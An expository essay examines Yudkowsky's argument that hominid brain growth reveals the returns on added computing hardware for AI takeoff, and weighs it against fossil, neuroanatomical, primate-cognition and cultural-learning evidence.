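# What the growth of hominid brains implies about returns on added computing hardware

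## Yudkowsky's question and what he concluded from it

Hominids here are humans and their extinct relatives on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Over several million years, their brains grew from about the size of a chimpanzee's to three or four times that, and they acquired language, then farming, then science, while chimpanzees acquired none of these. A brain computes with neurons much as a machine computes with chips, so this growth looks like evidence about how much ability a mind gains from more computing hardware.

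Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) raised this question as part of a larger problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the California research group that published the report. He started from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine smarter than any person could design a still smarter one, which could design another, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". Whether this process continues depends on what Yudkowsky called returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses resources to improve its thinking, then uses that improved thinking to make the next improvement, and each round may yield more or less than the last.

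To show why this matters for speed, he borrowed a measure from nuclear physics called k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor gives rise to. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if it is below. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that arrive late. Without them, output at the same k would have doubled every tenth of a second.

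For an AI, the wait for new chip factories is the equivalent of the late neutrons. If large gains in ability require enormous amounts of new hardware, takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) has to wait for the factories. If moderate additions are enough, an AI could rent existing machines.

Hardware here means the amount of computing material, whether neurons or chips. Algorithms are the ways that material is organised and used. A marginal return is the gain from adding one more unit to what is already there, such as the gain from the last neuron added rather than the average gain across all neurons.

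Writers quote brain ratios of both three and four, and Yudkowsky has used both. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects a 2008 blog debate between him and the economist Robin Hanson. In one post there, he says that humans have a brain three times as large as that of a standard primate of human body size, and a little later that a big-brained human has about four times the cranial volume of a chimpanzee. The ratios differ because a typical primate as heavy as a person would have a bigger brain than a chimpanzee has. The 2013 report uses four, but its argument would be the same with three.

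### From brain size to returns

Yudkowsky begins by playing down the evidence from brain size. He writes that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are almost certainly algorithmic. His reason is that natural selection can easily change the size of an organ. *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, had a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. If enlarging that brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner.

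This is a reasonable inference, but it assumes that our ancestors could have given birth to and fed larger-brained children all along. If they could not, brain size might have increased slowly for reasons unrelated to algorithms. So the slow growth is decent but not conclusive evidence that scaling alone was not enough.

Yudkowsky does claim to refute a rule, held by some sceptics of machine intelligence, that each equal step in ability requires multiplying hardware by the same factor. If each step required ten times as much hardware, a fourfold increase would yield six tenths of a step, and two steps would require a hundredfold increase. Hominids plainly did not need a hundredfold increase on top of their better algorithms to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*. This refutes the rule as a universal law about hardware and algorithms together, but not a weaker version in which extra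 neurons bring logarithmic gains for any fixed algorithm and better algorithms account for the remaining gains.

Yudkowsky goes further by considering energy. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's supply, and an animal can also use energy for other things, such as its immune system or muscles. He reasons that in a species near evolutionary equilibrium, one more unit of energy should add about the same number of surviving offspring wherever it goes. If an extra unit did more good in the immune system, selection would favour animals that moved energy there from the brain until the advantage was gone.

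If a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%, the brain should shrink under some conditions. Extra thinking may be of little use. An animal that already outwits deer gains nothing from being better at it, so it uses less energy instead. Or extra neurons may add little thinking, because one part of the brain scales badly and limits the rest. Yudkowsky illustrates this second case with meals that each need a bun and a hot dog. Every bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on. Nine meals take 54 units. If the buns took no work, 54 units still wouldn't be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55.

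Hominid brains grew and used more energy. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms must have raised the return on further neurons, and that throughout hominid evolution more neurons kept improving thinking and more thinking kept increasing the number of offspring. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient lamps can raise total spending on lighting because people buy more light when they get more for their money.

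### A toy model

A simple model, illustrative and not based on data, shows how much this argument can establish. Let *n* be the number of neurons in the brain and *c* the fitness lost per neuron, so that the whole brain reduces fitness by *cn*. Let *e* be how effective the algorithm makes each neuron, so that the total amount of thinking is *en*. Selection settles on the *n* that maximizes the fitness benefit of thinking minus *cn*.

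Suppose first that the animal needs a fixed amount of thinking and has no use for more. Then *en* has to stay constant, so *n* falls as 1/*e*, and an algorithm twice as good needs a brain half the size.

If the benefit is instead *a*·ln(*en*), where *a* stands for how valuable thinking is, one more unit of brain adds *a*/*n* to the benefit. Setting that equal to the cost *c* gives a best size of *a*/*c*, which does not depend on the algorithm. Because ln(*en*) = ln(*e*) + ln(*n*), a better algorithm adds the same benefit to a small brain as to a large one, and so gives no reason to change size.

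If the benefit is *a*·√(*en*), one more unit adds *a*√*e*/(2√*n*), and the best size is *a*²*e*/(4*c*²). The best brain size is now proportional to *e*, so doubling the quality of the algorithm doubles it.

So if better algorithms alone caused hominid brains to grow, the benefit of thinking rose faster than logarithmically over that range. This is the useful part of Yudkowsky's inference, because on a logarithmic curve equal gains take exponentially more hardware. But many curves rise faster than a logarithm. Suppose the benefit rises as (*en*) to some power *p* between zero and one (*p* = 0.5 is the square root). The best brain size then grows as *e* to the power *p*/(1 − *p*), so very different combinations of *p* and *e* can produce a fourfold brain.

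| Power *p* | Extra benefit from doubling the neurons, algorithm unchanged | Improvement in the algorithm that produces a fourfold brain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 256-fold |
| 0.5 | 41% | 4-fold |
| 0.8 | 74% | 1.4-fold |

Every row ends with the same brain. To tell the rows apart, we would need to know how much the algorithms improved, and nobody can determine that from a skull.

Better algorithms may not have caused the growth at all, since a lower cost *c* or a higher value *a* also enlarges the brain. In the logarithmic case, better algorithms have no effect on brain size. But if a richer diet halved the cost of brain tissue and cleverer rivals doubled the value of thinking, *a*/*c*, and therefore brain size, would quadruple with *e* unchanged. In the square-root case, halving the cost would be enough by itself.

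Yudkowsky's own account allows for this. In *New report*, his online announcement of the report, he attributed the rising return on brain size only "presumably" to better wiring. The report itself grants that selection on hominid brains probably intensified as competition among hominids came to depend on intelligence, which in the model is a rise in *a*. It also mentions runaway sexual selection, where everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly smarter than the rest. Small differences in thinking then lead to disproportionately large differences in number of offspring, and Yudkowsky says that in this case we should lower our estimate of how much the same thinking would help a machine working on a scientific problem.

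### Better thinking and more offspring

Natural selection acts on the number of surviving offspring, but the question about AI is about cognitive ability, so the report splits the return on brain size in two. The cognitive return is the improvement in thinking from a larger brain running the same algorithms. The fitness return is the increase in surviving offspring from better thinking. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the mathematician John von Neumann, his standard example of extreme human intelligence, who had one child.

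In the toy model, the power *p* is the product of two exponents. If ability rises as brain size to the power 0.8 and the number of offspring rises as ability to the power 0.25, *p* is 0.2. Swapping the exponents leaves *p* at 0.2, so evolution would take the same course. But doubling the hardware raises ability by 74% in the first case and 19% in the second. That difference is very large for someone planning to add chips to an AI, and we can't tell from brain growth alone which case is right.

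The same split weakens the opposite argument, that brains stopped growing after a fourfold increase because more neurons would not have helped. Childbirth is an obvious alternative explanation. A baby's head has to pass through the birth canal, which would explain why there are no mutants with heads three times the normal size, even if such heads would have made them superintelligent. Yudkowsky does not rely heavily on this explanation, though. Some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived, so the species does not seem to be right at the limit. Neanderthals, close relatives though not our direct ancestors, may also have had larger brains than modern humans.

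From this he infers that there has been no strong selection for larger brains as such very recently. That limits how large the fitness return from a bigger brain could have been, but we can't tell from it whether extra neurons had stopped adding much ability or extra ability had stopped leading to many more children. He also points out that a brain could shrink while its algorithms improve, as in the fixed-need case of the model, so a halt in growth would not mean that people had stopped getting smarter.

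Yudkowsky discusses differences among living people only briefly. He mentions a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ and warns that childhood nutrition or disease could produce it. He puts more emphasis on von Neumann, whose scientific output was far more than twice the average although his brain was not twice the average size. Yudkowsky thinks something other than size is a much likelier explanation than a huge return on a slight increase in size. His one firm conclusion is that a brain 25% larger cannot automatically make its owner superintelligent, because people with such brains already exist.

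### The conclusion and the bolder versions of it

Yudkowsky concludes that the fourfold growth "tells us very little quantitatively" about the returns on larger brains with constant algorithms. He keeps two qualitative claims, that better algorithms raised the marginal cognitive return on brain size and that the fitness return on additional thinking did not fall off sharply. The toy model suggests that even these claims depend on algorithms having driven the growth. In the online announcement, Yudkowsky warned readers to treat brain growth as evidence about fitness returns, "not as direct evidence about an intelligence scaling factor from brain size".

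Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans to algorithms, and he also considers whether part of it was a one-time gain from being able to accumulate knowledge. He says he thinks he knows relatively little about size in general as a form of investment. The argument often circulates in a much stronger form that treats the whole difference as a return on size. In that version, evolution got from chimpanzees to moon landings by making the brain a few times larger, so a few times more hardware should do something similar for an AI.

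Yudkowsky's practical lesson is less modest. He concludes from the record that gains in intelligence have not required exponential increases in computing power, and says this fits models in which an AI makes large gains on existing hardware. The lesson holds for hominids, whose algorithms improved over millions of years while their brains added neurons. Whether it holds for an AI depends on how quickly that AI's algorithms improve.

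Yudkowsky had made bolder claims earlier. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he asked readers to compare a fivefold growth in hominid brains over five million years (his figure for the ratio varied) with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, he said that doubling a brain, and properly integrating the new half, seems to do far more than letting two ordinary brains talk to each other. But he also wrote in 2008 that a human might have little more raw mental power than a chimpanzee and simply use it less wastefully, in which case another sixfold increase in processing power might not give a human superhuman ability.

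Taken together, his remarks in the debate and the report rank three ways of adding intelligence. Adding more minds helps least. As he put it in 2008, four chimpanzees do not equal one human, and he thinks science gains more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. Making a single mind larger or faster helps more, because its parts share information directly instead of through speech. Better algorithms help most, and he observes in support that the dominant species on the planet does not have the fastest neurons.

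When Yudkowsky pointed out that a human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times, Hanson answered that this was "far from sufficient" to show that natural selection had avoided diminishing returns. Less than a week later he wrote that he had "yet to comprehend this argument". He also doubted that algorithms belonged at the top. He agreed that better designs for minds probably exist, because evolution is a clumsy designer, but he argued that this does not show how much of a mind's power comes from its design and how much from the particular things it knows, or how easily anyone could find many improvements in quick succession. Yudkowsky replied that he did not deny diminishing returns altogether, only that they set in before the human level.

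Hanson was right on the narrow point that the factor of four by itself is compatible with steeply diminishing returns, provided the algorithms improved enough. The energy argument in the 2013 report supplies the step that was missing in 2008, or at least spells it out, since Yudkowsky had already suggested then that modern brain size was a new equilibrium that better software had produced. With that step, the argument supports a lower bound on the returns, though it still doesn't give a number for it.

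### Whether hardware alone could start a runaway

At one point, Yudkowsky takes seriously the idea that sheer quantity of hardware might be enough. Improvements in hardware and algorithms raise each other's value. He compares this to a company buying an innovation that costs a million dollars and makes everything 1% better. The purchase is terrible for a company worth ten million dollars but excellent for one worth a billion. Similarly, a better algorithm is worth more to a mind that runs it on more neurons. Hominids with spider-sized brains would have gained so little from each algorithmic improvement that many of those improvements would never have spread. He thinks brain size and algorithms may have driven each other upward this way during hominid evolution.

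An AI might then behave like a pile of uranium, which can go critical when someone adds more of the same bricks. Extra hardware would multiply the return on every other improvement, which could push k from below one to above it. Yudkowsky worries that the owners of a system that can already improve itself somewhat will get excited by the early results and run it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He gives no probability for this, writing that he sees "very little way to get any sort of quantitative grasp" on it. For the same reason, he dismisses attempts to predict when AI will arrive by extrapolating the growth of computing power. Each improvement in algorithms changes what a given amount of hardware can do, so no fixed amount of hardware makes a machine a match for a brain.

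## What fossils and other species show about brain size

Yudkowsky claims that most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans is algorithmic. This is partly a claim about anatomy, which researchers can study by counting the neurons in both species and comparing how they connect.

### A larger primate brain

*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* (Franchini and Pollard, 2015) gives neuron counts of about 86 billion for the human brain, 28 billion for the chimpanzee's and 33 billion for the gorilla's. The human count is just over three times the chimpanzee's, about the same ratio as for brain volume. But total counts are a poor guide to ability. An elephant has about 251 billion neurons, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps control movement. Only 5.6 billion are in the cortex, the outer layer that handles most perception, planning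 and language.

Humans have about 16 billion neurons in the cortex. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, estimates that this is roughly twice the number in other great apes. So the increase in hardware is about threefold across the whole brain and about twofold in the part that probably matters most for thinking.

*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compared 41 mammal species, using a method that dissolves brain tissue and counts the cell nuclei. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as the cortex gains more of them, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons weighs nearly fifty times as much. Primate neurons hardly grow, so the same increase makes the cortex only about twelve times as heavy. Humans fit the primate pattern. On this view, a human brain is a scaled-up primate brain with the number of neurons expected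 for its size.

That is some evidence against a radical redesign, but two machines with the same number of chips can run very different programs. Cell types are a little more informative, and Lancaster finds little new about them in humans. No known type of neuron is unique to humans among primates, and the proportions of cell types in each layer of the cortex are the same across the great apes. The human cortex seems to contain more copies of the same local circuits. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, reaches a similar view for mammals in general, and notes that the human frontal cortex is about the size expected for a great ape with a human-sized brain.

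The long-distance wiring differs more. Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, used brain scans to trace 18 bundles of nerve fibres in humans, chimpanzees and macaques. They matched each point on the human cortex to the point in the other species with the most similar connections. The worst matches were mainly in the temporal and parietal lobes, at the side and upper back of the brain, in areas that people use for language and understanding others. One bundle, the arcuate fasciculus, reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans. Chauvel, Uszynski and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary signatures in deep white matter architecture*, found the same extension when they compared 39 humans with 39 chimpanzees. The human scans in both studies were sharper, which makes small differences less trustworthy, but the arcuate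 difference is large and studies have found it repeatedly.

Individual human neurons also differ from those of rodents. Tore, Monni and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, review recordings from living tissue that surgeons removed during brain operations. Human neurons in the upper layers of the cortex have about twice the total length of dendrites, the branches that receive signals. They can fire at up to 338 pulses per second, against 215 in mice, and their connections recover faster after heavy use. This is good evidence that human neurons are unusually capable, but because the comparisons are with rodents, apes could share some or all of these features. Any features that chimpanzees share would not explain the gap between them and humans.

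Lancaster reports that human neurons have longer and more branched dendrites than chimpanzee neurons in every cortical area examined so far, and about four times as many spines, the small swellings where most incoming connections attach. Humans also have twice as many cortical neurons, so they have roughly eight times as many connections. The strengths of these connections change as a brain learns, and they are the closest equivalent to the adjustable numbers, or parameters, in an artificial neural network. By this measure, human hardware grew about eightfold, so the same lead over chimpanzees implies a smaller return on each doubling.

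So both the hardware and its organisation changed, and nobody knows how much a longer fibre bundle contributes to human ability. "Mostly algorithmic" is still a reasonable guess, but anatomy doesn't establish it. Yudkowsky based it mainly on timing, arguing that humans should have evolved sooner if size had been enough.

### Seven million years of skulls

Brains do not fossilize, so researchers measure endocranial volume, the space inside the skull. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives averages for most known hominids, some of which appear below. Chimpanzees average 405 ml.

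| Species | Approximate date (years ago) | Average volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 ml | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* (Asia) | 1.3–0.1 million | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 | 512 ml | 2 |
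| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 | 426 ml | 1 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | before 12,000 | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | present | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

Hominid brain volume rose about fourfold in seven million years, with most of the increase in the last two million. Ability did not always change with size. Hominids were making stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago, which no living ape does in the wild, and Tattersall and colleagues find no growth in the brains of the australopiths who probably made them. Human brains today are also about 11% smaller than in the late Ice Age. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that language made thinking more efficient, so that a smaller brain was enough. If so, better algorithms allowed the brain to shrink, but this is a guess, and researchers cannot test it from skulls.

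The growth was also uneven. Gingerich's *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (2022) groups 233 fossils into periods of 100,000 years and finds four phases. Brain size stayed roughly level from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, levelled off until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew again until near the end of the Ice Age. The phases partly depend on the grouping, since with periods of 50,000 years the two growth phases can't be distinguished from random change. Gingerich could not match the turning points to any simple change in climate, wildlife or hominid behaviour.

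Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, asked whether brains grew within species or mainly when new species appeared. They ran their models on a thousand versions of the data from 285 skulls, varying the dates, body weights, species labels and family trees. After allowing for body weight, they found that brains grew over time within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. One would expect this acceleration if larger brains and better culture or language each made the other more valuable, much as Yudkowsky supposed for hardware and algorithms.

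Tattersall and colleagues had concluded the opposite a year earlier, that most increases came with the arrival of new species. This matters for Yudkowsky's argument about energy, which concerns individuals of one species competing to leave more offspring. If growth came from one species replacing another, the surviving species might have had some other advantage and just happened to have a larger brain. Püschel and colleagues have the better case, because they tested both patterns on the same skulls and allowed for uncertain classification. But Tattersall and colleagues think that anthropologists recognise too few species, and two successive species classified under one name would look like growth within a species.

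*Homo naledi*, from South Africa, and *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, lived within the last few hundred thousand years, when other hominids had brains two or three times as large. Their small bodies account for part of the gap. Tattersall and colleagues think both lineages kept the small brains of their ancestors.

If so, larger brains were not a net advantage everywhere. Yudkowsky's claim that more neurons remained beneficial throughout hominid evolution describes the lineage that led to us, which we are studying because its brains became large. Gingerich excluded both species from his analysis as outliers, which is sensible for tracing our own ancestry but hides the cases where growth brought no net benefit. *Homo floresiensis* is also hard to reconcile with a close link between ability and brain volume. Mahon credits it with sophisticated tools and perhaps seafaring,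 though its brain was barely larger than a chimpanzee's.

### How fast brains could have grown

Yudkowsky assumed that natural selection can easily change the size of an organ, and the fossils allow a rough check. About two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation (SD) of the average. If one SD of brain size is about 12%, tripling the brain takes ln 3 / ln 1.12, or about 9.7 SD. Gingerich uses 10%, which gives 11 SD.

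Gingerich compared every pair of dated samples and estimated that average brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations (SD) from one generation to the next, sometimes up and sometimes down. Field studies of living animals give almost the same median. Tripling brain size meant an increase of 9.7 SD, which would have taken 9.7 / 0.15, or about 65 generations, if every change had been upward. At 25 years per generation, that is about 1,600 years.

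No population is likely to have evolved this fast. Gingerich had no skulls from consecutive generations, so he extrapolated the figure from much longer gaps, and errors in dating and measurement inflate it. When he averaged and smoothed the data, the step fell to 0.003 SD per generation, which would make the tripling take about 80,000 years. Even this lower rate is roughly thirty times the average over the whole 3.2 million years, which was about 0.0001 SD per generation.

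Genetic evidence also suggests that brain size is easy to change. Franchini and Pollard review an experiment by Boyd and colleagues on a stretch of DNA that controls a gene active in the growing brain. The human and chimpanzee versions of this DNA differ by 16 mutations. Mouse embryos with the human version grew a larger cortex than those with the chimpanzee version. Franchini and Pollard note that the mice may have carried different numbers of copies of the DNA, and that nobody had yet tested whether such mice think any better as adults.

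So Yudkowsky was probably right that brains could have grown much faster. He attributes their slower growth to ancestral algorithms that made poor use of extra neurons, but energy is an obvious alternative explanation. The brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons, according to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. A human body with a chimpanzee's number of neurons would spend about 8% of its energy on the brain instead of 20%. The share is far higher in childhood, and Mahon puts it at over 65% of resting energy at the age of four or five, when other people have to provide the child's food.

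In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) compares 31 pairs of related primates and argues that bodies tend to grow first and brains later, and that brains grow substantially only in species that move to a richer diet with more fruit. He finds a similar path in hominids. His evidence for the delay is not very secure, since an earlier analysis of the same primates found no delay and his result depends partly on using different statistics. A better diet also cannot be the whole explanation, because on Gingerich's dates sustained brain growth began some 800,000 years after stone tools gave hominids access to meat and marrow.

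Selection for larger brains may also have been weak, since a steady rise of 0.0001 SD per generation would need almost none. But the rise does not look steady. During periods when brain size was roughly level, it changed less than it would have by chance, which Gingerich takes as a sign that selection acted against both larger and smaller brains. This suggests that brains usually stayed near the best size for their circumstances and grew when that size increased.

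That helps Yudkowsky's energy argument, which assumes a species near such a balance, but it also removes much of the support for his claim about algorithms. In the toy model, better algorithms, food that is easier to get and greater benefits from thinking can all raise the best brain size. The slow growth is evidence that a larger brain was not worth having under the conditions of the time, but it doesn't show which of these three was missing.

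### Memory and self-control in other species

Living species offer another test, since their brains vary in size and researchers can measure their behavior. A group called ManyPrimates tested 421 animals from 41 primate species. An experimenter hid food under one of three identical cups, and the animal chose a cup immediately or after 15 or 30 seconds. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) then compared the scores with brain size.

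Species with larger brains did better, and each doubling of brain mass was associated with about 8 percentage points more correct choices. Guessing would give 33%. The link was weak across all 41 species but very strong in the 11 species with at least ten animals tested. Brain size relative to body size did not predict the scores. This fits the idea that the absolute amount of hardware matters, and that a large animal does not need all its extra neurons to run its body.

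The test may not have measured memory, though. Larger-brained species scored higher even with no delay, and their scores fell at the same rate as other species' scores as the delay grew. Van Schaik and colleagues suspect that larger-brained species were better at paying attention. The 8 points per doubling also don't prove that returns are logarithmic, because the analysis assumed a logarithmic relation and scores cannot exceed 100%. Extending the line to a human-sized brain gives about 95%, so a human and something far more capable would get nearly the same score.

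Birds show how much ability can vary at a given brain size. The main example in *Bird brains* (Chappell 2016) is a test of self-control by Kabadayi and colleagues. Animals first learn to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. They then get a transparent tube and have to resist reaching straight for the food through the wall. Ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains are more than 25 times as large, and jackdaws did better than capuchin monkeys, whose brains are 12 times as large.

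Part of the explanation is that birds pack their neurons more tightly. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many as a primate with a brain of the same size, and more of them are in the forebrain. But even if the raven's count is doubled, the chimpanzee still has about twelve times as many neurons. Either the birds' neurons are better organised for this problem or the problem doesn't need many neurons. Chappell warns against concluding much from a single task, and several bird species improved with practice, which suggests that familiarity with transparent objects also affects the scores.

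Larger brains still went with better performance among birds, as among primates. But neither comparison shows the return on size with algorithms held constant. A chimpanzee and a marmoset differ in wiring, lifespan, diet and upbringing as well as in number of neurons, and all of these may have changed along with brain size. The slope of performance against brain size across species therefore combines the effect of more hardware with that of everything that evolved alongside it. If better algorithms tend to come with larger brains, as Yudkowsky thinks they did in hominids, the slope makes hardware look more valuable than it is.

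### Large brains as a by-product

Everything so far assumes that hominid brains grew because they helped their owners survive and reproduce. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes a simulation in which human-sized brains evolve without any direct selection for brain size or intelligence.

The simulation follows females whose genes determine how they divide their energy at each age between growing a brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain uses some of its energy to learn skills, which help the female get more energy from the environment by foraging alone, cooperating or competing. The chance of dying is the same for everyone, and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Selection therefore acts directly only on the number of follicles. Larger brains evolve when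 the genes that enlarge them also tend to increase the number of follicles, as happens when a skilled individual has more energy to spend on both.

In the simulation, australopiths evolve human-sized brains if individuals face more environmental problems that they solve alone and if returns to learning also diminish weakly instead of strongly. When returns diminish strongly, a few skills bring in most of the available energy and further learning adds little, whereas weakly diminishing returns let someone who is already skilled gain a good deal by learning more. *Homo erectus* and earlier species evolve under strongly diminishing returns, while *Homo heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals and modern humans need weakly diminishing ones. More cooperation makes brains smaller, because individuals can rely on the skills of others.

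The match with real adult brain sizes is less impressive because González-Forero and Gómez-Robles chose the mix of problems for each species to give the right adult brain and body sizes, and adjusted the learning settings by hand. How the simulated brains and bodies grow to those sizes is a fairer test, and the simulation gets several of these growth paths wrong. Simulated Neanderthals reach full brain size far too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles. The simulation does better on childhood, which is long and includes a growth spurt before adolescence at about the right age.

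The term "by-product" is also less damaging to Yudkowsky than it sounds. The simulation has no direct selection on the brain because it holds survival constant and makes fertility depend only on follicles. Brains in the simulation still lead to skills, skills to energy, and energy to offspring. The number of steps between the brain and the offspring doesn't matter for inferring fitness returns from brain growth. When González-Forero and Gómez-Robles add up the direct and indirect effects, a larger brain usually raises fitness early in the process, when brains are the size of *Homo habilis*'s.

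By the time brains in the simulation reach modern human size, their total effect on fitness is slightly negative. Somewhat smaller brains would be better, but they do not evolve because every gene in the simulation that changes the brain also changes something else. If real genes work like this, a species can evolve a brain larger than is best for its fitness, and the last part of the growth is little evidence about returns. Yudkowsky's argument that energy should bring the same return in every organ assumes that selection can adjust each organ separately. The simulation shows that this assumption matters, but how often it holds for real genes is an empirical question.

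The simulation also cannot settle the cognitive return on brain size, because it assumes that adult skill is proportional to adult brain mass. Returns diminish only when skill is converted into energy. The need for weakly diminishing returns agrees with Yudkowsky's view that the fitness return on better thinking did not fall off sharply. But González-Forero and Gómez-Robles suggest that culture kept those returns high by letting people learn what their whole group had discovered, so that a large brain was worth having partly because of what others had already worked out.

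## How much of the human lead comes from culture

If large brains were an advantage partly because people could learn from their group, much of what humans can do depends on the work of many brains. Nobody could design a rocket without learning from other people. Comparing the moon landings with what a chimpanzee does means comparing centuries of shared work by millions of people with what one animal learns in a lifetime. The gap that matters for returns on hardware is the one between a single human mind and a single chimpanzee mind, which could be far smaller.

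### Gains that come only once

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky grants that the moon landings are a poor measure of a single human brain, because humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and far better at telling each other things. He compares the problem to an investment portfolio that returned 20% last year. The better the shares did, the worse the bonds must have done. Similarly, the more of our technology we credit to large populations or writing, the less we can credit to bigger brains and better algorithms.

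The human lead can't be divided neatly between culture and individual ability, because chimpanzees could not have used writing. Yudkowsky imagines someone objecting that chimpanzees wired to pass skills directly between their brains would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. If individual ability and shared knowledge multiply each other, there may be no fact about how much each contributed. We can still ask what would happen if brains improved while the stock of knowledge stayed the same, which is closer to the question about hardware.

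Language and writing let knowledge build up over generations, and a species can only start doing that once. If most of the human lead came from starting to accumulate knowledge this way, a mind with four times as many neurons as ours would not gain an equally large lead over us.

Yudkowsky replies that people might be 1% of the way past this threshold rather than 99%. We pass on skills slowly, through speech, while AIs could copy a skill whole or run thousands of duplicates of one Einstein. But he also considers that the first 1% may be worth more than all the rest. For example, a thousand individuals who share a little might outdo a hundred million who share nothing, while a thousand who share everything might still lose to a hundred million who share a little. As evidence against this, he mentions the printing press, which seemed to bring larger gains than speech or writing had. That is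 suggestive, though a lot else changed in the centuries after printing began.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how the accuracy of copying affects culture. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, it takes an average of 1/(1 − *p*) attempts for someone to get it wrong. That is 10 attempts when *p* is 90% and 20 when it is 95%. So a slight improvement in memory or attention could double how long a group keeps a skill, even if its members hardly seemed cleverer. But the number of attempts has no upper limit. It is 200 when *p* is 99.5%, and a machine that copies its skills exactly need never lose one. This favours Yudkowsky's view that a lot of the gain remains, provided there are still useful things to discover and keep.

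Yudkowsky is less impressed by a similar argument about general intelligence. Humans can grasp ideas that chimpanzees cannot represent, such as the number thirty-seven. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* supposes that any mind at the human level can think whatever is thinkable. Yudkowsky answers that some people probably cannot understand linear algebra. With endless paper and patience, such a person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra.

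Yudkowsky concludes that hominids probably did cross some thresholds, but he is "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past". Humans cannot expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. These limits are good reasons to think that minds could go well beyond ours, but weaker reasons to expect much from size, since an AI might copy skills or rewrite its code without being any larger. He has not shown that more hardware would carry a mind across the next threshold.

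### Children, apes and lemurs on the same tests

The cultural intelligence hypothesis is the view that humans outdo other apes mainly because they learn from one another. Its best-known evidence comes from a 2007 experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, who gave a set of tests called the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and a group of children aged two and a half. *The lemur baseline* (Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler, 2020) describes the tests.

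The battery has 16 tasks. Ten are about the physical world. For example, the subject has to remember which cup hides a reward, track the reward as an experimenter moves the cups, or pick the larger of two amounts. The other six are social tasks, such as using a person's hints to find food, following someone's gaze, or copying a demonstrated solution to a problem.

Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but children did better on the social ones, above all in learning from a demonstration. This counts against attributing the human lead to hardware, because the children already had much larger brains than the chimpanzees. If the extra neurons made children better at reasoning in general, children should have done better on the physical tasks too.

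This reading has some obvious problems. The children had most of their mental development ahead of them, so the result is weak evidence about adults. The social learning score came from a single task, and the demonstrator was human, which probably helped the children.

A tie on the physical tasks also means little unless the tasks can detect differences in ability. Fichtel and colleagues provided a check by giving the battery to three species of lemur, primates with much smaller brains than apes, and comparing the results with earlier scores from apes and monkeys. The table gives the statistically reliable differences from chimpanzees on the battery's six groups of tasks. It leaves out a task that involved raking in food with a stick, because lemurs and monkeys lack the necessary grip. "Theory of mind" here means working out what someone else is looking at or trying to do.

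| Species | Brain volume | Animals tested | Chimpanzees scored higher on | Chimpanzees scored lower on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 ml | 106 | – | – |
| Orangutan | 377 ml | 32 | space | – |
| Olive baboon | 167 ml | 5 | – | – |
| Long-tailed macaque | 64 ml | 10–13 | space | theory of mind |
| Ruffed lemur | 32 ml | 13 | space | – |
| Ring-tailed lemur | 23 ml | 26–27 | space, quantities, social learning | theory of mind |
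| Grey mouse lemur | 1.6 ml | 9–16 | space, causality | – |

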